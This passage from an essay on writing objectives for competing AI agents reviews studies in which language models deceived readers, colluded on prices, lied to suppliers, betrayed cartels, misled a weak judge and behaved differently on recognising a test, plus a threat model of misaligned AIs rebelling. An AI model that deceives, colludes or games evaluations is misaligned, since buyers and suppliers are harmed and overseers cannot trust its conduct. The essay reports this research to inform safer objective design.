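Competitive success can also mean persuading an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. The procedure was the same for each task:

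1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story.
2. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, chose the one they preferred.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.
4. They compared the trained model with the original on new items, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

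The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and problem | Qwen's gain | Qwen's flagged messages | Llama's gain | Llama's flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
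| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model falsely claimed that a watch case was made of silicone. The gains with simulated readers extended to human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

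The summary figures make the effect sound larger than it was. El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, so greater popularity doesn't always require more deception.

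These results fit the first explanation, that a model does whatever is rewarded. They don't show that the habit carries over to other tasks, because the tests used new examples of the same tasks. They also don't isolate the effect of competition. Both training methods rewarded the winner of a comparison, so training on each message's absolute rating might have produced just as much deception.

The study provides even less evidence of spite, since the deception mostly harmed readers, not rivals. Its closest measure of hostility is populist rhetoric, which includes attacks on political opponents. This rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's election messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's, but attacking opponents may simply win votes. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that competitive pressure in a debate brought out aggressive and inflammatory language, so hostile words in a contest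 don't show that a model is spiteful.

### Evidence from moving models between settings

The clearest evidence of transfer concerns cooperation. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate in one game, then moved it to Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. Two populations of 100 agents, one trained and one untrained, received the same prompt to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time in the trained population and 21.6% in the untrained one.

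The trained behaviour therefore persisted in a new setting and despite instructions to behave differently. Aggressive training might leave an equally lasting habit, but this experiment didn't test that. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents cared about each other, because a successful trade can benefit both sides. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that practice in many cooperative environments helped smaller agents, trained from scratch, work with new partners in new places.

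Other experiments suggest that behaviour keeps following the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models to debate before a judge. When the researchers prompted the model proposing answers to give wrong ones, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual level. But when they prompted the critic to mislead a weak judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge continued to believe them. A habit learned through long training might be harder to remove than behaviour produced by a prompt.

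Learned behaviour can also change. Weis and colleagues' extorting agents became more cooperative, but only after further training against each other.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to separating a model's preferences from its expectations. In a trust game, a model decides how much of $10 to send to someone who may return some of the proceeds. After antisocial training, the model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $1.1, compared with $3.4 after prosocial training and $2.3 without either kind of training. Yet the antisocial version predicted that it would get back $13.2 if it sent the full $10, slightly more than the $12.6 the prosocial version predicted. Pessimism about the partner therefore doesn't explain its lower offers. They could reflect indifference to the partner as easily as spite, because the model was keeping money, not paying to destroy someone else's.

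The antisocial models also treated people who used an AI assistant worse than other partners. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, they sent $7.3 to a generic person but $3.7 to someone using an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about $8.6 to each. A test with only one kind of partner could miss this kind of hostility.

A test with only one decision could also mislead. *Coopshift* (2026) compared models at different stages of training and found that a version that cooperated more in single decisions could lose that advantage in repeated play, where each move affects the partner's next one.

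Researchers have a way to estimate how much a model values other players' results. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fitted a formula for preferences to GPT-4o's choices in several games, and found that a little fine-tuning shifted the estimates substantially. Applying the same method before and after zero-sum training could show whether the model starts to give negative weight to a rival's result. The estimates would need support from direct tests such as the harmful button, because the fine-tuned models' choices didn't always match their stated beliefs.

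## Writing objectives for strategic agents in the real world

When a company puts an agent to work, a written objective takes the place of the scoring rule. Consider an invented company that sells coffee to offices and lets an AI agent set its prices and negotiate with its suppliers. The owner is choosing between two objectives:

- Beat the rival's market share by the end of the quarter.
- Earn as much profit as possible over a rolling twelve months, within stated limits.

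### What each clause rewards

The first objective combines several features that encouraged aggression in games. "The rival's" makes the score relative, and "beat" means that only finishing ahead counts. "Market share" counts sales even if they lose money. "By the end of the quarter" sets a deadline.

Suppose offices buy 1,000 boxes of coffee a month, 450 from the company and 550 from its rival. A box costs the company $6 and sells for $10. The owner will compare market shares in the last month of the quarter, and the agent has three options for that month:

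| Option | Company's sales | Rival's sales | Company's share | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at $10 | 450 | 550 | 45% | $1,800 |
| Cut the price to $5 | 600 | 400 | 60% | −$600 |
| Pay the rival's main supplier $1,000 to stop serving it | 450 | 300 | 60% | $800 |

Both aggressive options win the quarter. The third, the supplier deal, does so without any extra sales, because the company's share rises when the rival's sales fall. The objective gives the agent no reason to prefer the price cut, which benefits buyers, to the supplier deal, which leaves 250 orders unfilled. An agent that is still behind in the last week also has nothing to lose by gambling, as GPT-5.2 reasoned in Payne's mining dispute.

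Under the second objective, keeping the price at $10 is best for that month, but driving the rival out of business may be more profitable over a longer period. Suppose the $5 price would bankrupt the rival after three months, and the company could then earn $3,000 a month alone. The price war costs $7,200 in lost profit, and the company earns $1,200 more in each later month. It is still $3,600 behind after six months, but $3,600 ahead after twelve. A long horizon therefore makes removing a rival more attractive, as it did in Gathering. A six-month window would remove that incentive here, but it would also give the agent less reason to build good relations with suppliers. The stated limits therefore matter a lot, because a ban on selling below cost would rule out this price war whatever the window.

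### Why an owner may still choose aggression

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by telling an agent to pursue something else, which economists call strategic delegation. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1999) traces the idea to John Vickers (1984) and to Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987). In their models, a firm that gives some weight to relative profits or to sales makes more profit than rivals that only maximise profit.

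The duopoly from the section on relative scoring shows how it works. The price is $1 - Q$, production costs nothing, and two firms that maximise profit earn 1/9 each. Now one owner tells its agent to maximise the difference between the two profits:

1. That agent produces 1/2, whatever its rival does.
2. The rival still maximises its own profit, so it cuts its output from 1/3 to $(1 - 1/2)/2 = 1/4$.
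3. Total output is 3/4 and the price is 1/4.
4. The aggressive firm earns 1/8 and its rival earns 1/16.

The owners' choice of objective is itself a game:

| | Rival maximises own profit | Rival maximises the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Owner chooses own profit | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| Owner chooses the difference | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

This has the structure of Chicken, since an owner facing an aggressive rival does better to choose its own profit.

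Owners can also choose something in between, by telling the agent to subtract $\lambda$ times the rival's profit from its own. If the rival uses weight $\lambda_2$, the first owner earns most when its agent produces $1/(2 + 2\lambda_2)$. When both use the same weight, each firm produces $1/(3 - \lambda)$. The two expressions are equal at $\lambda = 1/3$, so neither owner gains by moving away from that weight. Each firm then earns 3/32, or about 0.094, compared with 0.111 if both had simply maximised profit. With only these two weights to choose from, the owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma:

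| | Rival uses λ = 0 | Rival uses λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner uses λ = 0 | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.090, 0.120 |
| Owner uses λ = 1/3 | 0.120, 0.090 | 0.094, 0.094 |

This fits the conclusion of *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) that delegation hurts every firm when all firms choose their output at once. When firms choose one after another, delegation helps those that choose late and hurts those that choose early.

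The advantage depends on the rival knowing the agent's objective. If the rival doesn't know and keeps producing 1/3, the aggressive firm earns 1/12, less than it would by maximising profit. A rival that learns from past sales might work out the objective and cut back, but until then aggression reduces the firm's profit.

The result also depends on firms competing through quantities. The coffee agent sets prices, which can reverse it. As an invented example, suppose production is free and each firm sells $1 - p_i + p_j/2$ units, where $p_i$ is its own price and $p_j$ is its rival's. If both firms maximise profit, each charges 2/3 and earns 0.444. If one firm instead maximises the difference between its profit and its rival's, it charges 1/2 and the rival responds with 5/8. The aggressive firm then earns 0.406, which is more than its rival's 0.391 but less than the 0.444 it earned before, partly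 because the rival also cuts its price.

Koçkesen and colleagues prove that a firm with relative concerns also out-earns its rivals in standard models of price competition. But their proof that an owner will choose such an objective covers quantity competition and games with a similar structure. An owner should therefore ask whether an aggressive objective would earn more than a plain one, as well as whether it would beat the rival. In the example, the owner would do best with an agent that gives the rival's profit a positive weight of about 0.26, which would raise prices for buyers. An aggressive objective might make more sense for the agent's supply contracts, because ordering large volumes in advance is more like choosing a quantity.

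### Agreements, disclosure and rules

Owners in such a dilemma might try to agree on less aggressive objectives. For competing sellers, this would be hard to distinguish from an agreement to raise prices. When both firms in the duopoly maximise the difference between their own profit and their rival's, buyers get the product at cost, so the agreement would come at the buyers' expense. Such an agreement looks more attractive for states that use agents in a crisis, because no customers benefit from their rivalry.

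Making objectives public could help owners check that others are keeping such an agreement. But publicity also makes an aggressive objective profitable, since the rival gives way only if it knows about the objective. In the Chicken table, the first owner to publish a binding aggressive objective gets 1/8. Disclosing objectives to a regulator would be safer than disclosing them to rivals.

A rule about conduct, such as a ban on selling below cost, avoids part of the problem because it applies to every owner at once. Owners don't have to trust their rivals' stated objectives, though somebody still has to detect violations.

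### Patient sellers and collusion

Agents that maximise their own profit over a long period may also stop competing. In the duopoly cartel described earlier, each firm produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. One that cheats earns most by producing 3/8, which brings in 9/64. If its rival then returns to competitive output for good, both earn 1/9 from then on. Using the earlier grim-trigger formula, cheating doesn't pay when

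$$\gamma \geq \frac{9/64 - 1/8}{9/64 - 1/9} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53$$

Sellers that reset their prices every day would normally be far more patient than they need to be to avoid a destructive fight, but the same conditions also help them keep prices high. An agent told to maximise the difference between its own profit and its rival's has no such reason to collude, because colluding with an equal rival leaves that difference at zero.

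Learning agents can reach this outcome without anyone telling them to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) lists the main studies. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained by Q-learning, the kind of method used in Gathering, colluded on prices without an explicit agreement (tacit collusion). Fish and colleagues (2024) found the same among language models that could see one another's prices. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that collusion weakens when the agents differ from one another, as they usually would in real markets.

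An early experiment in *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) had two language models set prices without communicating. The competitive price was 6 and the monopoly price was 8. In the run the paper presents in detail, the sellers settled at around 7. Collusion can become explicit when agents can exchange messages. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about eight-round auctions, every model tested used private messages to negotiate price floors, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

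A ban on discussing prices with competitors would cover the auction agents, but it might not cover two sellers that each learn to keep prices high without communicating. To detect that, the owner or a regulator would have to monitor the prices.

### Vending machines with rivals next door

The closest current experiments to the coffee company come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such businesses in one location, where they can see each other's prices, trade and send emails.

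Li and colleagues studied 20 Arena games with 13 models. Each agent had instructions to run its business profitably, with no encouragement to deceive or collude. They used a language model to classify 2,583 emails between agents and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. With two other models as judges, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%.

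These figures don't measure aggression directly. The researchers treated price cuts as ordinary competition. About 21% of the misaligned emails involved collusion, in which rivals stop competing with each other, which harms buyers. About 65% contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. For example, the agents made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their bank records. The main judge confirmed no intent to deceive in the available reasoning summaries for false claims, though a summary can omit a motive.

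The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the writer a misaligned one. They were 1.58 times as high when the writer was short of stock. This second link was weaker, and it was no longer statistically clear with the other judges' labels. More capable models did not behave better or worse. The study is observational, so it can't show that receiving misaligned emails or running short of stock caused the misconduct.

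*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July 2026 game in which a cartel formed and collapsed. Three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus, but the management never intervened.

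Short-term profit explains the betrayal. If three sellers evenly split hypothetical sales of 90 bottles a day at $2.15, and each bottle costs them $1.50, each seller makes a profit of $19.50. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent and takes every customer makes $57.60 a day until they respond. Сизов describes the task as earning more than the other models, which would be a relative objective, while Li and colleagues examined instructions that set profit as the only goal. Sol's move would make sense under either objective.

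Newer models also behaved differently under the same scoring. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. The two models faced different opponents, which could explain part of the change. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which tested eight models in a simulated coffee supply chain, similarly found that misconduct depends on both the agent proposing it and the counterparty.

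However, Opus 5.5 was not honest in general. In one solo run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false figure. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. The coffee company's second objective would reward the same lie, since any margin a supplier loses adds to the company's profit. An owner who bans price-fixing but doesn't mention honesty puts no limit on how the agent negotiates with suppliers, which is its other main task.

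### Choosing the terms

An owner can score the coffee agent on its own profit instead of its rank, but profit depends partly on luck. If the price of coffee beans doubles, a good agent will look bad. Koçkesen and colleagues cite this as a reason to pay managers partly on relative performance, since a shock that hits every firm cancels out of the comparison. The owner could get the same benefit by comparing the agent with similar sellers in other cities, which it has no way to harm. This comparison will be less exact, because other cities have different customers, but it follows the same logic as the split tournament pools described earlier. In the same essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Oesterheld notes that academic conferences can likewise avoid assigning reviewers to papers that compete with their own.

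Scoring an agent over a rolling period removes the incentive to gamble at the last minute, but it also removes a natural date for judging the agent and replacing it, though the owner can still hold reviews at irregular times. A fixed end doesn't always make conduct worse. In the one-year Arena games, the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. Li and colleagues had expected a rise. Agents may have tested one another early on and then settled into a routine.

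Penalties and hard limits fail in different ways. If the owner charges the agent $5,000 for an illegal price agreement but detects only one in ten, the expected penalty is $500, so an agent that would gain $800 still profits on average. A hard limit forbids the violation however profitable it is, but the owner has to define what is forbidden. "Don't harm competitors" would forbid winning customers with lower prices, while "don't fix prices" doesn't cover dividing up customers. *LemonadeBench* (2026), a simulation of lemonade stands, proposes comparing sellers with and without explicit bans on anti-competitive behaviour. That would show whether models obey such limits when breaking them is profitable.

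The agent also needs some way to respond to an attack. Otherwise, a rival can undercut it or take its suppliers without fear of retaliation. But the threat of retaliation also holds cartels together, and answering lies with lies could spread deception through a market. The owner might let the agent match a competitor's price but forbid it to threaten price cuts in advance or to lie in response to lies.

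Put together, these choices suggest a longer version of the second objective:

> Maximise average monthly profit over the next twelve months. Never sell below cost. Never discuss prices, customers or output with a competitor. Tell suppliers and customers only what you have checked. You may match a competitor's price. Ask a manager before signing any supply deal that would stop a competitor from buying.

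This blocks both aggressive options in the first table, but it still allows tacit collusion. It also prevents the agent from clearing old stock at a loss, and the agent will sometimes wait for a manager while a competitor acts.

### The case for risk-averse agents

An owner can also make large gambles less attractive by giving the agent diminishing returns. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its proposed utility function is

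$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth, including expected future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a certain $40 is worth 0.33, while an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.32, so the AI takes the $40.

Forethought's main concern is an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, which might rebel because it has nothing to lose. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment for cooperating. The AI with $\alpha = 0.01$ would accept about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of being paid. The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it may fail with extremely powerful AIs.

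The formula makes the AI treat a given bet the same way however much money it has. This is an advantage over the square-root scoring considered for Diplomacy, which restrained small powers much more than large ones. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the AI needs at least a 73% chance of winning to accept a bet that wins or loses $100, whether it has $500 or $50,000, so a company doesn't become more willing to gamble as it grows.

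The owner has to match $\alpha$ to the size of the decisions. With $1,000 at stake, the same AI would need to be almost certain of winning, which would make it useless for most business. At $\alpha = 0.000001$, an AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000 but still avoids enormous ones. That seems better for an agent that should take ordinary commercial risks but never risk the whole company.

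Too much risk aversion can also encourage petty misconduct. Forethought describes an AI that would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Risk aversion discourages gambles, but aggression is often safe. Lying to a supplier about a competing quote risks little, and a price agreement might appeal to a cautious agent because it makes profits steadier.

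An owner could apply the formula to the company's profits by writing it into the agent's objective, but that would guide the agent only as far as it follows the objective. Forethought instead wants training to make AIs cautious about resources they control themselves, so that they stay cautious even if their other goals turn out wrong. It suggests that AI companies start by measuring how risk-averse their models already are.

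### From the game to the market

Real markets differ from these games in ways that could make agents more or less aggressive. Games have exact scoring rules, while an instruction such as "stay competitive" leaves the agent to decide whether it means earning a living or beating everyone else. In League and Dawson's wargame, nuclear weapons were used when one side had to settle a dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the wording of such instructions could matter, though they ran the game only a few times.

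Having more rivals weakens the incentive to attack any one of them, for the same reason as in the twelve-player commons game. It also makes collusion somewhat harder. In the duopoly's market, the discount factor needed to sustain a cartel rises from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.64 with five and 0.75 with ten. Sellers that change prices daily would have discount factors well above these. The bigger obstacles are agreeing on a price and detecting who undercuts it, though software that tracks every competitor's price makes detection easier.

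The possibility of exit also discourages lying but lets an agent drive rivals out of business. A supplier that catches an agent lying can stop dealing with it and warn others, so the agent loses more by lying than it would in a game where the victim has to keep playing. Whether driving out a rival is profitable depends on how easily new sellers can enter. If another coffee company would appear as soon as prices rose, the earlier price war would never earn back its $7,200 cost.

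Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Claude Fable 5.2 running the solo vending business. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible set-up and customer complaints as possible test questions, and placed only small orders. Restraint or ruthlessness in such a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat a real supplier.

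Tests with real money avoid this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. But eight of the businesses shown had made only 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142. Agents that can barely find customers have little opportunity to fight over them, so their peaceful conduct is weak evidence of how more successful agents would behave.

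The design of the objective may not transfer either. Caftory and colleagues warn that hand-written rewards often fail when the environment or the number of agents changes. An owner should therefore retest the coffee agent when a competitor enters the market or changes its agent, even if the objective stays the same.

Published advice is similar. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 report mentioned earlier, divides the risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and calls for ways to test systems together, not only in isolation. Li and colleagues suggest watching agents more closely when they are short of stock or have just received a dishonest message, and requiring them to check facts before stating them. They haven't tested whether these measures reduce misconduct. A sensible trial for the coffee company would run the same agent under each objective against several kinds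 of rival, including one that cheats and one that offers to fix prices, and record the effects on suppliers and buyers as well as on profit.
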